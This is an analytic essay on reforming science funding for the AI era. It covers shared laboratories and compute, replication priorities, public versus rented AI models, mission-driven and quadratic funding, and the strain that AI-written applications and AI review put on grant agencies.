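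Suppose a $30 million microscope would be worth $5 million to each of ten universities, because each would use it a tenth of the time. No university would buy it alone, but by buying it together they would gain $20 million. Taxpayers who fund a shared instrument also don't have to guess which hypothesis is right, since it can be used to test many. They still have to guess which kinds of question will matter, because an instrument suited to one kind may be useless for another, as a telescope is for testing a depression drug.

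The comparison with telescopes works less well for compute, because a government that bought chips once would soon own outdated ones. Emmanuel Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, points out that computer hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years. Before running costs, a $100 million telescope that lasts 40 years costs $2.5 million a year, while $100 million of chips that last four years cost $25 million a year.

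Public money would still pay salaries if it shifted to facilities. The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories employ about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff on a budget of about $20 billion a year, or about $500,000 per person. More of the people paid would be engineers and technicians, and fewer would be professors and students.

Automated laboratories are the newest kind of shared facility. King defines a self-driving laboratory as one that chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments by itself within a set field. NSF is putting an initial $380 million into laboratories that researchers can program remotely. Kratsios thinks incompatible instruments are an obstacle as well as money. Many instruments store their data in formats that only the manufacturer's software can read, and scientists can spend months getting two machines to work together. He wants the national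 laboratories to insist on open standards. They buy a great many instruments, while no single university buys enough to make that demand.

Even a large facility would have to ration its time. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without more testing capacity, AI will only move the backlog to the laboratory. Suppose a facility can run 1,000 experiments a month and AI systems request 50,000. If access is free, every group has a reason to request any experiment that might help, but if each of 200 groups gets five experiments a month, it has to choose the best five. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and let AI agents and scientists trade such resources, which would move experiments to whoever valued them most. But if groups could also pay with outside money, the richest would get most of the time, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that economic value cannot capture every outcome that matters.

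Compute raises the same rationing problem. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), which drew on discussions with 47 people from seven countries, observes that universities must already decide how to divide limited AI resources between researchers and fields. Public compute grants would help researchers who cannot pay for compute. Republic of Science cites Boudou and McKeon's finding that extra public compute let researchers study newer and less popular topics. This is some evidence that such grants could offset AI's tendency to draw scientists towards the same subjects.

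These grants could be small in some fields. Each result that OpenAI released in October cost roughly $330, so $1 million would pay for about 3,000 results of that kind. However, mathematicians could not have bought them even with the money, because OpenAI had not released the model.

### Producing results or checking them

A laboratory that builds on a false finding wastes its money, whether people or machines do the work. Kratsios cites studies in which researchers failed to replicate between half and two-thirds of the psychology findings they tested, and an estimate that unreliable preclinical research misdirects $28 billion a year. AI systems that learn from this literature may repeat its mistakes. Kratsios wants journals and agencies to require data and code in a form that software can check, and to offer prizes for confirming or disproving influential papers. The National Institutes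 of Health (NIH) has started an agency-wide initiative on replication.

Software can rerun an old analysis cheaply, which may expose a coding mistake. Checking whether the original sample happened to be unusual takes a new experiment, and the money for it must come from elsewhere in the budget.

Whether a new experiment is worth the money depends on what other scientists are about to do. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being false, and a $1 million replication would show whether it is. If laboratories are about to spend $10 million on work that would be useless if the finding were false, checking first saves an average of $5 million and costs $1 million. If they are about to spend only $1 million, checking costs twice what it saves on average. A funder should therefore pay to replicate mainly the findings that others are about to build on.

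Heidari and Mohseni want funders to pay for explanation as well as replication, so that people understand findings that have been verified, and they want universities to credit this work as research. But this would be expensive. At the rate assumed earlier, giving ten people a full understanding of each group of results in OpenAI's October release would take 744 mathematicians working for a year. At $200,000 each, that is about $150 million, more than 1,000 times the roughly $120,000 that the computing may have cost.

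A funder could spend less by paying for explanations of only the 20 results that other work relies on most. By the same arithmetic, this would take 40 mathematicians and $8 million. It fits the priorities Heidari and Mohseni suggest, but it leaves about 350 groups of results that perhaps nobody can explain.

They also propose that every grant applicant submit an AI-use plan, similar to the data management plans that many funders already require. Applicants would state which parts of the research will use AI and how the team will continue to understand the work and control its direction. They contrast this with guidance such as the European Commission's, which reached its fourth edition in October 2026. Such guidance is based mainly on research integrity, including accountability and confidentiality, while in an AI-use plan applicants would also describe what the team will still be able to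 do itself.

An AI model can write a convincing AI-use plan, so the plan would be only paperwork unless the funder tested what it promised. Heidari and Mohseni accept that nobody can observe whether a scientist chose a hypothesis or just approved the one AI ranked first, and they prefer to test what people can do. If a plan promised that two team members could defend the analysis without AI, the funder could question those two people before paying the second half of the grant.

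### Owning models or renting them

Most scientists who use the best AI models depend on a few companies. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model, or change it in the middle of a study, which would leave nobody able to repeat the first half. Heidari and Mohseni worry that the design of these models will make some questions easier to study than others. They recommend publicly governed or open models, which would be accountable to scientists. King warns that AI scientists could concentrate scientific power, and Jeannot fears that poorer institutions will supply results to systems they can't afford to use.

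The United States has mostly chosen to work with AI companies. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI developers and chip makers. Kratsios explains that the computers needed to train the best models cost billions of dollars and that no university can match the companies' pay. The government keeps some independence by building specialised models from data that only it has.

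A rich country could afford its own general model. A $4 billion computer that lasted four years would cost $1 billion a year, or half a percent of the American government's R&D spending. Keeping up with the best models would be harder. If the length of tasks that AI can complete continues to grow tenfold a year, the rate METR measured in 2026, a public model one year behind the best would complete tasks only a tenth as long. Scientists with a choice would use a company's better model, and the public one would go unused.

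But a public model could be useful without being the best. A scientist who keeps a fixed copy of it can repeat an analysis ten years later, which is impossible if a company has retired the model. A public model could also check the work of private ones. This is easiest where a correct answer is simple to recognise. Where checking takes judgement, a model that is a year behind might miss the most important errors.

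Governments that rent AI systems could require companies to keep old versions available for a set number of years. They could also rent from at least two companies so that research could continue if one withdrew. A large research agency has enough money to bargain for better terms, but a single laboratory does not.

### Missions or breadth

The White House's July announcement lists 18 challenges for the Genesis Mission, including finding new uses for existing drugs, analysing 150 petabytes of space data, and designing parts for nuclear weapons faster. Kratsios argues that private investors already put plenty of money into AI, so a government contributes most by directing AI at problems whose solutions would help solve many others, as sequencing the human genome did.

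He also says a problem suits today's AI when it has a huge number of possible answers, plenty of well-organised data and a clear measure of success. Predicting protein shapes had all three. These criteria are sensible advice on where AI will work but a poor guide to what is worth knowing. A disease with 200 known patients has little data because it is rare, but its patients are just as ill. None of the 18 challenges is mainly about mathematics or human behaviour.

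Jeannot objects to who sets the goals. He describes Genesis as a geopolitical decision more than a scientific one, since it is meant to keep the United States ahead of China, and he thinks national security and industry will therefore decide its priorities. According to 李, Democrats in Congress complained that the administration's priorities would squeeze out basic research in favour of commercial fields such as AI, fusion and robotics. The title of Tech Policy Press' *OSTP Vision for Science Is a Golden Age for Corporations* makes a similar charge. Yet voters may reasonably want science to serve national goals, and with a mission they at least know what they are paying for.

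Kratsios does not want missions to take the whole budget. He points out that Bernhard Riemann's abstract work on geometry later made Einstein's general relativity possible, which no one planning a mission would have predicted. Heidari and Mohseni say funders should keep a wide range of questions open. If AI makes small projects cheap, this might not take much money. One percent of the Genesis commitment is $50 million, enough for 5,000 projects at $10,000 each.

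Someone still has to choose the 5,000. One method Kratsios mentions is quadratic funding, in which many small contributions attract more public money than one large contribution. In its standard form, a project receives

total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

If 100 people each give $1 to a study of a rare beetle, the study receives $10,000, of which the government pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the study receives $100 and the government pays nothing. The formula favors questions that many people care about a little, and it would not protect a question that almost nobody has heard of. One person could also get the larger subsidy by posing as 100 people, which AI makes easier, so a funder would have to check who the contributors were. Kratsios notes that the method has shown promise for open-source software but has little evidence behind it in science.

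### Choosing between cheap applications

A grant application used to show at least that someone cared enough to spend weeks writing it. AI removes that evidence by making applications quick to write, and it also increases their number. Kratsios reports that submissions to leading AI conferences have risen by as much as 60% in a year. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications and funds 1,000. If three reviewers each spend five hours on every application, reviewing takes 150,000 hours. If AI doubles the number of applications, reviewing takes 300,000 hours and the agency still funds 1,000.

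The quickest remedy is to let AI do the reviewing too. NIH and NSF both prohibit this (Ray 2026, *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*). Existing models are also not very good at it, since the best one in the TASTE experiment agreed with researchers' preferences between proposals only 60% of the time. Better models might fix that, but Hochberg and Thrall (2026, cited by Heidari and Mohseni) warn that science may reorganise itself around AI evaluators. For example, applicants who knew which model would judge them could revise a proposal hundreds of times until the model rated it highly, and then choose research that it tended to rate highly.

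Heidari and Mohseni would let AI check statistics, code and references when journals review papers, while a named person judges the central argument and answers for the decision. They would also limit how many papers each author may submit, to protect the time of the people judging them. A funding agency could limit grant applications in the same way. Allowing one application per person per year would push scientists to submit their best idea, although they might submit their safest one instead. It would also encourage them to put colleagues' names on extra applications.

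Some agencies could avoid much reviewing by drawing lots among applications that pass a basic check. Britain's Metascience Unit has studied partly random awards. A lottery is fair when reviewers can't tell good proposals from very good ones, but it needs a limit on applications per person. If 900 people each submit one proposal and one person uses AI to submit 100, that person has a tenth of the entries.

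The unit has also studied having applicants review one another. If every applicant has to review five other proposals, the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. However, applicants have a reason to mark down their rivals, and people who used AI to write a proposal may well use it to write their reviews.

Kratsios wants agencies to try a range of other methods:

| Method | How it works | Main risk |
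|---|---|---|
| Golden ticket | One reviewer can fund a proposal that the others reject | The reviewer may favour friends |
| Fast grant | Applicants spend 30 minutes on a form and hear within 48 hours | Short forms are the easiest for AI to mass-produce |
| Regranting | Chosen scientists give money to others, outside their own institutions | Money may follow personal connections |
| Prize | The funder pays only for a result | Only applicants with money can afford to try |
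| Long grant to a person | A scientist gets years of support without a fixed project | Past success may be a poor guide once AI does the work |

A private foundation in Denmark has tried golden tickets, and NSF has begun to test them. In the Danish scheme reviewers don't know who the applicants are, which gives unknown scientists a better chance. But when anyone can produce a polished proposal, anonymous review may hide the most useful evidence left, which is the applicant's record.

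The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, takes the opposite approach. It gives scientists about $10 million each over seven years, with little paperwork. Kratsios cites a comparison in which HHMI's scientists produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists on federal grants. The size and length of the awards, as well as the freedom they gave, may explain some of the difference. The comparison was made before AI could write such papers, so a funder that copied HHMI now would need to judge scientists by questioning them as well as by reading their papers.

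Several of these methods give individuals more power, so it matters who they are. GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out 'Golden Age' AI Vision for American Science* reports that Democrats at a hearing on the White House plan asked whether changes to grant review would increase political influence over awards. Kratsios replied that ordinary peer review can discourage ambitious proposals. He may be right, but that doesn't address the concern, because a review system can discourage ambition and still keep politicians away from individual grants.

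Ray's model shows how political suspicion and AI review could make each other worse. Scientists who think politics is directing the awards can carry on as normal, refuse to review, flood the agency with proposals, or refuse and flood at once. The agency responds with more AI reviewing and higher pay for human reviewers. Members of the public accept AI review, reject it or go to court. People tend to copy whichever strategy seems to be working for others. The amount of AI reviewing the agency needs is

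AI use needed = (share of scientists refusing + 1.5 × share flooding) ÷ capacity of AI at full use

Suppose AI at full use could do all the reviewing that humans normally do. If 20% of scientists refuse to review and 40% flood the funding agency with proposals, the agency needs AI at 80% of full use. If 60% flood it instead, the agency would need 110%, so a backlog builds up however quickly it adopts AI.

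Trust does not appear in that formula, so an agency can process every application while the public stops believing in its decisions. Ray calls such an agency a "zombie" institution. How often agencies end up this way depends on how he runs the simulation. When he tracked individual scientists and members of the public, every agency ended up with an unmanageable backlog, and chance determined only whether trust recovered. When he used a coarser method, about half the agencies recovered fully and about one in six became zombies.

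Ray has not yet fitted the model to data, so these proportions are not forecasts for any real agency, but the mechanism is still worth taking seriously. In the model, repairing an institution faster only brings the same outcome sooner, while winning public acceptance of AI review can change the outcome. Raising reviewers' pay during a crisis can backfire because it looks like a bribe. An agency that wanted to use AI would therefore do better to test it openly while people still trusted the agency, and to publish how often its human reviewers overruled the AI.

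### Choosing without knowing the outcome

A government has to set its budget before anyone knows whether human scientists will become marginal. Some of these purchases would be useful either way, but others only if one forecast turned out to be right.

| Purchase | If people remain important | If people become marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and open instrument standards | People use them | Machines use them |
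| Replication of influential findings | Stops people building on errors | Stops machines building on errors |
| Prizes for clearly defined results | Pay whoever succeeds | Pay whoever succeeds |
| Small grants for neglected questions | Widen what people study | Widen what machines study |
| A large public computer for AI | May stand partly idle | Busy, until it is obsolete |
| Seven-year grants to individuals | Support good judgement | Pay for work machines could do |
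| Explaining machine-made results | Less to explain | Far more to explain, if the public wants to understand it |
| Closing most research training | Leaves a shortage of scientists | Saves money |

The first four do not depend on a forecast about AI, although a government would still have to decide how much of each to buy. The same is true of limits on applications and experiments with grant-making, because agencies will receive too many proposals long before machines can do all the research. AI-use plans are also cheap enough to try, provided somebody tests the claims in them.

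The other four are bets, and their risk depends on how easily a government could reverse them. It can rent compute for a year and cancel the contract if scientists don't use it. It can give a scientist seven years of support with a review after three. It can also delay funding explanation, since a proof that nobody understands in 2027 can still be studied in 2030, as long as there are still people trained well enough to do it.

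Research training is the hardest to restart, because the few remaining experts would need many years to train their replacements. A funder who was fairly sure that human scientists would become marginal could still move most new money into laboratories and compute, while keeping enough teachers and students in each field to reverse the decision.
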